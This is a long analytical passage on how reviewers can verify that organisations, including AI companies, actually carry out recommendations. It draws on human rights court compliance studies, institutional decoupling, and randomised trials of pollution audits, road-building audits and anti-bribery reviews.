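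In another case the Board asked for the wrong evidence. It had recommended that Meta's rule against blackface link to an explanation of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Meta reported that it was implementing this fully, but the Board listed the claim as unproven and requested violation rates from before and after the change. Those rates might help show whether the explanation affected users, but anyone could check whether the link existed by opening the page.

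An outside grader can also lose track of a change it has already accepted. In 2021 the Board recommended that Meta tell users when a single insulting word had caused a longer post to be removed, so that they could repost it without the word. Meta instead began warning people before they posted, which was arguably better. It reported warnings on more than 100 million pieces of content over 12 weeks in 2023, with users deleting their posts more than 20% of the time. But in a recommendation that Meta answered in February 2026, the Board asked for a similar feature for hateful content and added that Meta should provide a comparable one if the original "is no longer in effect". The Board apparently did not know whether the original warnings, one of its best-documented successes, were still in use.

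## Why organisations carry out only part of what is asked

Meta often agreed to only part of what the Oversight Board recommended, and governments do the same even when a court's orders are legally binding. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decides complaints against governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. It can order a government to pay victims, change a law or prosecute an offender, but it cannot force the government to obey. *A comparison of the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights* (Hawkins and Jacoby, 2010) examined 81 of the court's cases that had compliance reports. Governments had complied fully in 6% of them, partly in 83% and not at all in 11%.

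An organisation might carry out only part of a recommendation because it wants credit without making the harder changes, because it lacks money, staff or internal agreement, or because it thinks the rest is bad advice. A reviewer needs to know the reason, since it makes sense to press a company that is avoiding the harder changes but not one that has found a real mistake in the recommendation.

### Policies separated from daily work

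Organisations may carry out only part of what is asked without anyone being dishonest. One explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt many policies and procedures because the public, the courts and the professions expect them to. Having these rules brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. But general rules often fit particular tasks badly, and rules from different sources can conflict. Enforcing them all strictly would make an organisation less efficient, while openly dropping them would lose it support. Many organisations therefore keep the rules on paper and let staff work in whatever way is practical, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*.

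Decoupling is easier to maintain if nobody looks closely. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. Inspections become a formality, and people assume that others are doing their jobs. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this, because accepting an organisation's credentials is easier than checking its work. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with an AI company could also avoid checking its work closely.

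The invented company with the coding agent may be decoupled in this way, since it has a written logging policy but someone reads the flagged commands only once a week. Managers could sincerely believe the policy is working, so interviewing them would be a poor test. The evaluator would have to check when someone opened the logs.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not measure how common decoupling is. They took no position on whether decoupling makes organisations less effective overall, since committed staff may informally make up for rules that don't work. The theory is hard to test from documents alone, but separate ratings for laws and results, like FATF's, can help.

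### Dividing a judgment into separate orders

The Inter-American Court lists its orders individually, so researchers can see which ones a government has not carried out. *Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues, 2019) counts 1,782 orders in 238 cases, about 7.5 per case. The court marks each order as pending, partly complied with or fully complied with. It closes a case only when the government has complied with every order (Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa, 2024, *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance in the Inter-American Court*).

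A single label for a whole case hides these differences. Hawkins and Jacoby's 83% would include both a government that had carried out one of eight orders and a government that had carried out seven.

Hillebrecht argued in *Rethinking Compliance* that the ratings of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints before they can reach the court, give governments a reason to do the easiest parts of what is asked and stop. The commission rated both Brazil and Colombia as in "partial compliance". It had found that Brazil failed to protect Maria da Penha, whose husband repeatedly tried to kill her. By 2007 Brazil had convicted him and passed a law creating special courts and refuges for victims of domestic violence, but it had not paid the compensation it had agreed to. Colombia, which was responsible for a massacre in which its military agents had taken part, had paid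 compensation and begun investigations but had shown no progress in holding the perpetrators accountable.

Brazil did the harder parts first, but most governments do not. Haglund and Parente (2025), in *The Price of Justice*, cite two earlier studies of the court's orders:

| Type of order | Compliance in a 2014 study | Compliance in a 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Pay compensation | 55% | 64% |
| Prevent repetition, for example by changing a law | 23% | 30% |
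| Hold those responsible to account | 14% | 11% |

Other researchers found a similar pattern using different periods and samples, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. But it doesn't prove that the pattern is strategic, because even a government that wanted to carry out every order would probably finish the payments first. A single government office can often pay a fixed sum, whereas a prosecution needs evidence, police, prosecutors and a court, sometimes decades after the crime.

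### Doing the least that a reviewer will accept

Von Staden (2018), in *Pushing the Envelope*, expects democracies to obey the European Court of Human Rights eventually, but in ways that minimise the burden on them and let them keep control of decisions. He calls this "minimalist compliance" and uses the British ban on voting by prisoners as his example.

In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the United Kingdom's ban on prisoners voting was too sweeping because it covered all convicted prisoners, whatever their crime or sentence. In 2010 the court told the country to introduce legislation to change the ban. Parliament was opposed, so the government looked for measures that did not need a new law. In 2017 the government proposed to let prisoners vote while on temporary release or home curfew, and to tell people at sentencing that they would lose the vote in prison. *The Guardian*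 estimated that about 100 people would benefit.

The government first asked the Committee of Ministers, in which European governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, whether this would be enough. The committee agreed that it would, and the government put the measures into effect in 2018. Yet most of the people whose cases the court had decided would still have been unable to vote, because they were in prison on election day. Von Staden suggests that the committee may have wanted to end a long dispute with a generally cooperative country, or may have thought the court had gone too far.

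Hawkins and Jacoby call this *substitution*, because the government does something other than what the court ordered. In a *split decision*, it carries out some orders and not others. It may also move so slowly that full compliance never seems to arrive, or face a task so complicated that its progress is hard to judge. These categories describe what a government did, and the same outcome can have different causes. The invented AI company shortened the storage period because storage costs money, but its engineers might also have had a good reason to think 30 days was enough.

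### Limits of money, staff and agreement

Comparing orders of the same type makes it easier to separate inability from unwillingness. Haglund and Parente studied only orders to pay damages, which state an exact amount. Larger awards took longer to pay. In any given year, a government was about 80% as likely to pay an award of $136,000 as one of $50,000. The size of the award mattered less in countries that collected more tax relative to the size of their economies, as we would expect if some governments were short of money.

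But governments also paid some victims more readily than others. Compared with cases in which the victims were adults accused or convicted of crimes, governments were 3.2 times as likely to pay in a given year if all the victims were female, and 6.8 times as likely if all were children. The analysis controlled for the size of the award, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation. Haglund and Parente think that public sympathy makes governments more willing to pay. However, the comparison used only 71 cases. When they compared each group with all other victims, governments were still more likely to pay women and children, but they were not significantly slower to pay adults accused or convicted of crimes.

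Two and a half years after the judgment, Ecuador had paid only some of the damages it owed to four foreigners arrested in a drugs operation. It took about a year to pay a much larger sum to the family of a schoolgirl abused by a school official. Sympathy may explain the difference, but foreigners may also be harder to find and pay.

Some delays come from the need for agreement. Stiansen, in *Delayed but not Derailed*, studied the European court's leading judgments up to June 2016. About a quarter of judgments require new legislation. Compliance with these was lower at first but caught up in the long run, which suggests that parties were slow to agree rather than that parliaments were refusing to let foreign judges overrule them. Delays were also longer where more parties with different views could block a law. After a 2009 judgment on the detention of sex offenders, for example, German politicians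 agreed that they had to change the law but not on how to do it.

Stiansen also found some evidence of defiance, in that countries whose own courts cannot review laws were especially unlikely to legislate promptly. An AI company doesn't need a parliament's approval, so it has less reason to take years, although its security, product and legal teams may each be able to delay a change.

An organisation that receives many recommendations may also be overwhelmed. Haglund and Parente found that governments became slower to pay as orders against them accumulated. Hawkins (2019), reviewing von Staden's book *Strategies of Compliance with the European Court of Human Rights*, noted that many countries had complied with 90% to 100% of judgments, but the overall rate was 56.7%. Countries with lower rates tended to have more judgments against them. Those countries may have had too many judgments to carry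 out, or the governments that violated rights most often may also have been the least willing to stop.

Reviewers can contribute to the problem by making unclear requests. *Clarity and Compliance in the Inter-American Human Rights System* found that governments resist the court's orders less when the orders are clear, but that the court writes less clearly when it is unsure which policies would work. In the Universal Periodic Review, states carried out specific requests less often than general ones, but the specific requests usually also demanded more.

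### Telling strategy from incapacity and disagreement

Each explanation predicts somewhat different behaviour, although a company can have more than one reason.

| Evidence | Strategy | Incapacity | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted parts | They would hurt the company's interests, even if they are easy to do | They need money, staff or skills that the company lacks | The company thinks they would not work, whether they are cheap or costly |
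| Timing | Work speeds up before a review and stops afterwards | Work continues slowly between reviews | Reviews make little difference |
| Rewording | The company narrows the request and reports full success | It asks for more time or a smaller first stage | It proposes another way to reach the same aim |
| Reasons | They are vague or change when someone challenges them | They name a shortage that outsiders can check | They stay the same in similar cases |
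| New resources | The company finds another reason to wait | It finishes the work | It still declines |

A company might leave out the expensive parts of a recommendation because it is overstretched or because it has calculated that doing so serves its interests, so expense alone is weak evidence of its reason. An evaluator could instead compare two changes that each need two engineers for a month, only one of which would delay a product. If the company repeatedly makes only the change that causes no delay, a shortage of engineers doesn't explain the omission.

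Timing can also mislead, because honest people hurry before deadlines too. What happens after the review is more informative. If someone reads the coding agent's flagged commands every day in the month before the evaluator's visit and hardly at all in the month after, the company was probably doing it to satisfy the evaluator.

A reviewer can judge a reworded recommendation by asking whether the substitute would have prevented the original problem. Von Staden applied this test to the British voting measures, and they failed it in most of the cases. The Committee of Ministers is also required by its rules to check whether a government's measures prevent similar violations.

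A government's stated reasons are not always a good guide to its intentions. Stiansen notes that Italy has one of the poorest compliance records in Europe, although its parliament has never openly refused to change a law in response to a judgment. In Britain, the MP David Davies opposed votes for prisoners but wanted the government to obey judgments against deporting people to countries where they risked torture. This is some evidence of a real disagreement about who should make election law. But votes for prisoners were also unpopular, so politicians could both believe in the principle and benefit from it.

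How a company uses new resources is probably the best evidence of whether a shortage was holding it back, provided it said in advance what it lacked. Suppose it tells the evaluator that it will read flagged commands daily once it has hired two more people. If it hires them and gives them other work, the problem was its priorities. The evaluator should record the promised condition and its date, because otherwise the company can easily blame a different shortage later.

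### Ten recommendations and several scores

A score that combines different kinds of action can reward the easiest ones. Hillebrecht proposed averaging a government's score for payments with its score for other measures that help the victim. In one case, Portugal paid the full €1,750 it owed but did not clear the victim's criminal record, reopen the case or publish the ruling, so it scored 50%. Hillebrecht then combined this case with two others about free expression, and with a training programme meant to prevent repeat violations. The three cases averaged 58% and the programme scored 100%, so Portugal's total was 79%. The training programme therefore counted for as much as all the measures for victims in the three cases combined.

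Hillebrecht suggested that later versions could weight obligations differently, for example by how much policy would have to change. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator makes ten recommendations to an AI company. Seven concern reporting, such as publishing test results and listing changes to the safety policy. The other three are costly safeguards: a second round of tests before each release, stronger protection for model weights, and staff on duty at all hours to respond to alerts. The evaluator gives each reporting item a risk weight of 1 and each safeguard a risk weight of 7. The company completes all seven reporting items and none of the safeguards.

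| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple implementation rate | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Rate weighted by stated risk | 7 of 28 | 25% |
| Rate on the costly items | 0 of 3 | 0% |

If the weights are reasonable, 25% is a better summary than 70%. But the weights are judgements, and both the company and the evaluator may want a higher score. Each of the following changes raises the weighted rate without any of the safeguards being finished:

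| Change to the scoring | Calculation | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of each safeguard from 7 to 3 | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Split each reporting item in two and give each half a weight of 1 | 14 of 35 | 40% |
| Drop one safeguard as no longer applicable | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| Give half credit for a small trial of each safeguard | 17.5 of 28 | 63% |

Giving half credit for partly carried out recommendations has the largest effect on scores, and it may look the most reasonable. A company could more than double its score by running each trial for a week.

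The evaluator can prevent some of this by publishing the weights, with reasons, before the company replies. If the evaluator later splits a recommendation, the parts should share the original weight. A company that knows the weights can still choose the measures that earn the most points for the least money. That would be a sensible way to reduce risk if the weights were accurate, but if a weight were too low, the company could neglect a serious danger and lose few points. Publishing the result for each of the three safeguards next to any total is therefore safer.

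### Whether partial steps are later completed

Partial compliance can be a useful first step. A company might test a safeguard on a few servers before installing it everywhere, and a reviewer who treated this as failure would discourage careful work. But Hawkins and Jacoby doubt that partial steps usually lead to full compliance, and argue that governments often go no further.

Pérez-Liñán and colleagues estimated how long the Inter-American Court takes to declare the first sign of compliance with an order, and how long it takes to declare full compliance. They calculated the chance of compliance in each year and converted it into an expected wait. For example, a 10% chance per year means an expected wait of ten years.

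| Type of order | Years to first sign of compliance | Years to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pay compensation | 5 | 7 |
| Acknowledge the wrong, for example by publishing the judgment | 6 | 7 |
| Restore what the victim lost | 10 | 13 |
| Prevent repetition | 15 | 24 |
| Provide rehabilitation, such as medical care | 20 | 38 |
| Investigate and punish those responsible | 25 | 80 |

The long estimates are unreliable. The court first ruled in 1989, so nobody has observed an 80-year wait, and the figure means that full compliance is very unlikely in any one year. The table also doesn't follow individual orders from partial to full compliance. Even so, the gap is only one to three years for the easier types and at least nine for the harder ones. Partial payment is therefore a much better sign of full payment than an opened investigation is of punishment.

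Haglund and Parente's figures also suggest that governments usually finish paying once they start. Of 407 payment orders that the court had monitored by the end of 2023, governments had fully complied with 63% and partly complied with 13.5%. They had therefore paid in full on about 82% of the orders on which they had paid anything, though many may have paid the whole sum at once.

Progress also becomes less likely with time. Pérez-Liñán and colleagues found that the chance of full compliance peaked at about 18% in the third year after a judgment and had fallen to about 8% after ten years. An evaluator of AI developers would need a much shorter timetable, but could become more sceptical of a "first step" if the developer had not taken a second by an agreed date.

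Continued attention seems to increase compliance. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa estimated that holding a hearing on an unfinished order raised the yearly chance of full compliance by about three percentage points, compared with an average of about 6%. Most hearings were private, and the benefit depended on an active civil society. The court doesn't renegotiate its orders at hearings, so a government can't improve its record by getting an easier order.

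None of this evidence helps with recommendations that were wrong, because the court's orders are binding and the studies treat full compliance as the goal. An AI company may be right to refuse a mistaken recommendation. If it persuades the evaluator that the recommendation was wrong, the evaluator can mark it "reconsidered", as the NTSB does, and leave it out of the score. If only the company believes it was wrong, the company's score should not improve.

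## Experiments and natural experiments on verification

Most of the follow-up records described so far have no comparison group, so they cannot show what organisations would have done if nobody had checked. Some researchers have used *randomised trials*, which assign a new kind of check by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the check. Others have used *natural experiments*, in which a rule changes for some organisations and not for others. These are usually weaker evidence, because the two groups may already have been changing in different ways.

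The studies below concern polluting factories, workplace injuries, village roads and bribery. Several distinguish between more honest reporting and better behavior, which are easy to confuse.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its pollution, recommends improvements and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

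In practice, nobody trusted the audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing at least part of their data. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator was not following up on them, but the court rejected the request.

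Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
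- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

To set the accuracy pay, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the repeat reading and divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They then averaged these scores, so an auditor could in principle offset an understated reading for one pollutant with an overstated reading for another. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

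The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare how accurate the auditors' reports were under each system.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
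| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the colleges found.

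Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired it. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused much of the false reporting, and that the researchers had not simply recruited more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues also mention evidence from credit ratings. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

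### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups, including plants that had not submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

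The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. A plant can reduce its pollution a lot and still break the law. For example, the legal limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, was 30 milligrams per litre. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the average was 191 and the standard deviation was 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would bring the average plant to about 130, still more than four times the limit. A follow-up grade of "compliant" or "not compliant" would not show any of this improvement.

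Most of the reduction from honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, as the regulator's penalties would lead us to expect. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when plants were less than 50% over the limit, so honest audits gave those plants little reason to act.

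The trial tested the four parts together because the sample was too small to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. It did not jump in the comparison group, but something else could have changed that year. Auditors also reported more accurately at comparison plants soon after a surprise repeat measurement at one of their clients.

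The parts probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from looking for lenient ones. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could take the fee, skip the work and accept a bribe. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Higher pay alone would therefore probably have done little in Gujarat.

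The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but the benefit figure depends heavily on the value placed on cleaner water. They followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### More inspections are not always better

In a second trial, run alongside the first, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the regulator's own inspections (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too. Compliance rose only slightly.

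The researchers argue that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators. Using a mathematical model based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate is less certain than the trial's direct result because it depends on the model's assumptions about how regulators and plants behave. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so with better information it could have targeted its visits better still.

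Random inspections seem to have had a larger effect in American workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, had assigned randomly. Inspected workplaces had 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. The same study estimated that inspections could prevent 66% more injuries, at no extra cost, if the regulator chose the workplaces where they would help most.

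The two countries' results don't necessarily conflict, since one study counted injuries and the other measured compliance with pollution limits. Both suggest that a reviewer with few staff should concentrate on the most dangerous cases. But random checks are also useful, because an evaluator that checks only the recommendations it already suspects a company of ignoring will find many failures and learn little about the company's overall honesty. An evaluator could therefore check every high-risk recommendation and a random sample of the others.

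### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

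To find out how much money had disappeared, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from every road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other staff surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so his team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

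Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those certain to have one, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. These figures come from the formula

missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula slightly overstates large gaps. A village with a result of 27.7% had spent about 76% of what it reported, so about 24% was missing. At 19.2%, about 17% was missing.

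The estimate for roads alone is somewhat fragile. It falls to 4.8 points, and could be due to chance, when the analysis compares villages only within the groups from which Olken drew his random sample. When he included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was about nine points in every version of the analysis.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. Villages first audited during construction did no better than those audited only after the engineers had measured the road. The villages also appear to have put more into their roads, not just tidied their accounts, although this result was not statistically significant. An AI company might likewise do more if an evaluator announced, when making its recommendations, that it would come back to check every one.

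Even when villages knew they would be audited, nearly a fifth of spending was unaccounted for. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were failures of procedure, such as incomplete ledgers or missing receipts, that would not prove theft. Still, villages that auditors scored higher on administration tended to have less missing money, so a reviewer who finds poor records has a reason to look further.

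Punishment may explain some of the difference between villages. Officials rarely faced prosecution, but they had to answer to their neighbours. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, estimated missing spending fell to about 6%.

In villages certain to have an audit, more project jobs went to relatives of the people running the project, and the auditors did not check who got the jobs. This may have been innocent, since an official who expects an audit might want workers he can trust. But if it was favouritism, the audits shifted some corruption into hiring, where the auditors didn't look.

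### When the public does the checking

In the same villages, Olken tested whether residents could do the auditors' job. Project officials had to explain their spending at village meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the local elite. In some villages the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations. In others they added an anonymous comment form and had a summary of the comments read out at the meeting.

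The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and people discussed corruption more openly. On average, however, neither measure clearly reduced missing spending. Invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a personal interest in getting paid, but they did not reduce missing materials. Materials made up about three quarters of the costs, and villagers had very little to gain personally from checking how much gravel was delivered.

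The comment forms did reduce missing spending in villages where schools, rather than officials, handed them out. Officials could have given the forms to their supporters. Whoever distributes a survey can influence its answers by choosing who receives it, and the same problem would arise if an AI company chose which employees an evaluator could interview.

Publishing a company's replies to the recommendations it receives might have equally modest effects if nobody has both the knowledge and a reason to read them. Residents could at least see the road, whereas few members of the public could judge whether an AI company had corrected a flawed test, even if it published the details.

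### Bribery reviews and companies in Vietnam

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery reviews governments to stop companies from paying bribes abroad. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) examined whether the reviews had that effect on foreign companies in Vietnam. It focused on the Phase 3 reviews of enforcement, which began in 2010 and described how each country had dealt with bribery cases involving particular companies.

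Companies are unlikely to admit to bribery, and a review that makes prosecution more likely gives them more reason to lie. The researchers therefore used a *list experiment*. They gave a random half of the companies a list of three harmless things a company might do to speed up its registration in Vietnam, such as following the instructions on a website. The other half received the same list with a fourth item, paying an "informal charge". Each company reported only how many items applied to it, so nobody could tell whether any particular company had paid a bribe.

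The companies with the short list reported 1.629 activities on average, and those with the long list reported 1.882. The difference, 0.253, implies that about 25% of companies had paid a bribe to register.

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that registered before and after Phase 3 began.

| Home country | Registered before Phase 3 | Registered after Phase 3 began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
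| Members of the OECD convention | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Non-members | 21% | 27% | +6 points |

Bribery by companies from member countries therefore fell by 14 points relative to the others. The method, *difference in differences*, removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as the greater wealth of member countries. The researchers' preferred version also adjusts for the companies' industry, size and some other characteristics, and gives a relative fall of 19.3 points.

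Most of that 19.3-point difference comes from the comparison group. In the same calculation, bribery by companies from non-member countries rose by 14.4 points, so bribery by companies from member countries fell by only about five. To credit the reviews with the full 19.3 points, we have to assume that bribery by members' companies would otherwise have risen just as fast. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but it is reasonable, since many observers thought that corruption was growing in Vietnam after it joined the World Trade Organization.

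The more serious threat is that the reviews may have changed the behaviour of the comparison group. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call this *regulatory leakage*, which occurs when a rule reduces bad behaviour among those it covers but increases it among those it doesn't. Vietnamese officials who lost bribes from one group of companies might have demanded more from the other. In that case the 19.3 points would exaggerate how much the reviews restrained companies from member countries. According to the Duke Center for International Development, bribery by companies in the comparison group increased enough to cancel the reduction. In an article for a general audience, Jensen and Malesky conclude that the convention reduced bribery by companies from member countries but that its effect on bribery worldwide is still an open question.

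The survey also deliberately left out bribes paid through intermediaries. Both lists included hiring a local law or consulting firm as a harmless item, although such a firm may pay the bribe and hide it in its bill. If companies from member countries responded to the reviews by using intermediaries more, this would appear in the results as less bribery. In both Vietnam and Indonesia, the researchers may have recorded some bad behaviour as gone when it had only changed form.

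### Fear of punishment and fear of publicity

The OECD reviews could have influenced companies by making prosecution more likely or by threatening their reputations. Members of the convention opened 150 new investigations in the four years after Phase 3 began, up from 80 in the previous four, but a few countries accounted for most of the activity. Jensen and Malesky attribute the decline in bribery mainly to companies from countries that enforced their laws. They suggest that elsewhere, worries about reputation only stopped bribery from increasing.

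A comparison within Asia supports the idea that publicity has some effect of its own. Companies from Japan and South Korea, which belong to the convention but hardly enforced it, reduced their bribery by 21 points relative to companies from Taiwan and Singapore, which are not members. All four countries are similarly rich and depend heavily on exports, so the comparison is fairer than one between, say, Germany and China. It still relies on the assumption that the reviews did not affect the Taiwanese and Singaporean companies.

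Publicity can also persuade a government to change a law without achieving the law's purpose. Jensen and Malesky cite Kelley and Simmons, who found that countries on a human trafficking "watch list" were more likely to make trafficking a crime. It was still unknown whether such lists reduce trafficking. The Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering assessments have a similar weakness, because laws have improved faster than results.

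Scrutiny can also make people less forthcoming. About 26% of companies from member countries declined to answer a direct question about bribery before Phase 3, and 33% declined afterwards. The list experiment, which hid individual answers, showed no such increase in refusals. A researcher who relied on the direct question would have overestimated the reviews' effect, because some of the guilty companies had stopped answering.

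The same thing could happen in the surveys of AI companies that the Future of Life Institute uses for its scorecard. If companies learn that admitting problems lowers their grades, they may admit fewer even though the problems remain. A list experiment would not help much with so few companies, since it only gives averages for large groups. It might work for the employees of one large company, who would each see a list that included a missed safety step and report how many of the items they had seen at work.

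### Comparing the designs

The studies tested different combinations of checks, so their results cannot show how the individual checks rank in effectiveness, but they do show where each kind of effect appeared.

| Design | Effect on honest reporting | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body assigns and pays auditors, repeats some measurements and rewards accuracy (Gujarat) | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Less pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
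| Twice as many inspections, with the extra ones assigned at random (Gujarat) | Not the purpose of the trial | Compliance rose only slightly |
| Randomly assigned inspections (US workplaces) | Not the purpose of the study | 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses |
| Certain audit, with findings read out in public (Indonesia) | Little sign of a change in reported spending | Missing spending fell by about eight points |
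| Invitations and anonymous comments (Indonesia) | More open discussion of corruption | No clear average reduction in missing spending |
| Published reviews of governments (companies in Vietnam) | More companies refused to answer a direct question | Fewer direct bribes relative to companies from non-member countries |

The first design has the best evidence for honest reporting because the researchers had two measurements of the same pollution. It also shows that honesty and action need separate incentives. The auditors became more honest because their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant, while the plants polluted less because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An evaluator with excellent access to an AI company but no means of penalising it might report more honestly without changing the company's behaviour much.

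Site access mattered in every study that measured physical results. The colleges took their own samples and Olken's engineers dug up the roads, and in both cases the official paperwork was too favourable. But access alone was not enough, since the auditors the Gujarati plants hired could also enter the site and still filed false reports.

None of these studies isolates the effect of asking for repeated reports, which the UN treaty bodies do. The Gujarati plants had submitted yearly audits for over a decade before the trial, which suggests that repeated reporting does little if nobody checks the reports or acts on them.

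### What would carry over to AI companies

The trial in Gujarat began with 42 audit firms competing for work. Random assignment is much harder with AI companies because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in financial auditing, where it may be better to assign an auditor for several years. An outside body could likewise assign an AI evaluator for, say, three years and prevent the company from replacing it before then.

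Paying evaluators from a central pool would solve only part of the problem. METR takes no money from AI companies, so they can't punish it by withholding a fee, but they can refuse it access next time, which may be just as bad for an evaluator. For evaluators to be independent in the way the Gujarati auditors were, someone other than the company would have to guarantee their access as well as their pay.

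Repeat checks would transfer more easily. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests on the same version of a model, as the colleges repeated the auditors' measurements. It would need similar access, but only to a few items, and it would not have to publish any secrets. The two sets of results would normally differ somewhat, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Pollution in Gujarat also varied from day to day, so the researchers compared many readings.

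Random checks also work for a company's own claims. Suppose a company reports that it has carried out 20 recommendations, and three of these reports are false. An evaluator who checks four at random, the same 20% as in Gujarat, will pick at least one false report with a probability of

1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17) = 0.51.

Checking eight of the 20 raises the probability to 81%. The company must not know in advance which items the evaluator will choose, and the evaluator must be able to recognise a false report. A false report about staff training is harder to recognise than one about a server setting.

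An evaluator can ask for last Tuesday's logs, provided that the company has kept them and cannot alter them, whereas nobody can go back and measure the smoke or waste water a factory released that day. The invented company with the coding agent agreed to store its logs for 30 days rather than 90. An evaluator who visits every three months could then check only the last month, and the company could behave well for that month alone. This apparent concession on storage costs would also have weakened the verification of everything else.

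Leakage is a particular danger while reviews of AI companies are voluntary, because customers may move to companies that refuse to be reviewed. The number of recommendations that reviewed companies carried out would look good even if the total risk had not fallen. Evaluators should also watch for displacement inside a company. For example, a rule about testing before public release might lead a company to use a new model internally for longer without testing it.

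An evaluator could run a small randomised trial inside one company. Suppose it makes 20 recommendations of similar difficulty, picks ten at random and tells the company that it will verify only those. The company then carries out eight of those ten and five of the others. If verification made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big in favour of the verified group about 17% of the time, so the evaluator would need to combine results from several companies or several years.

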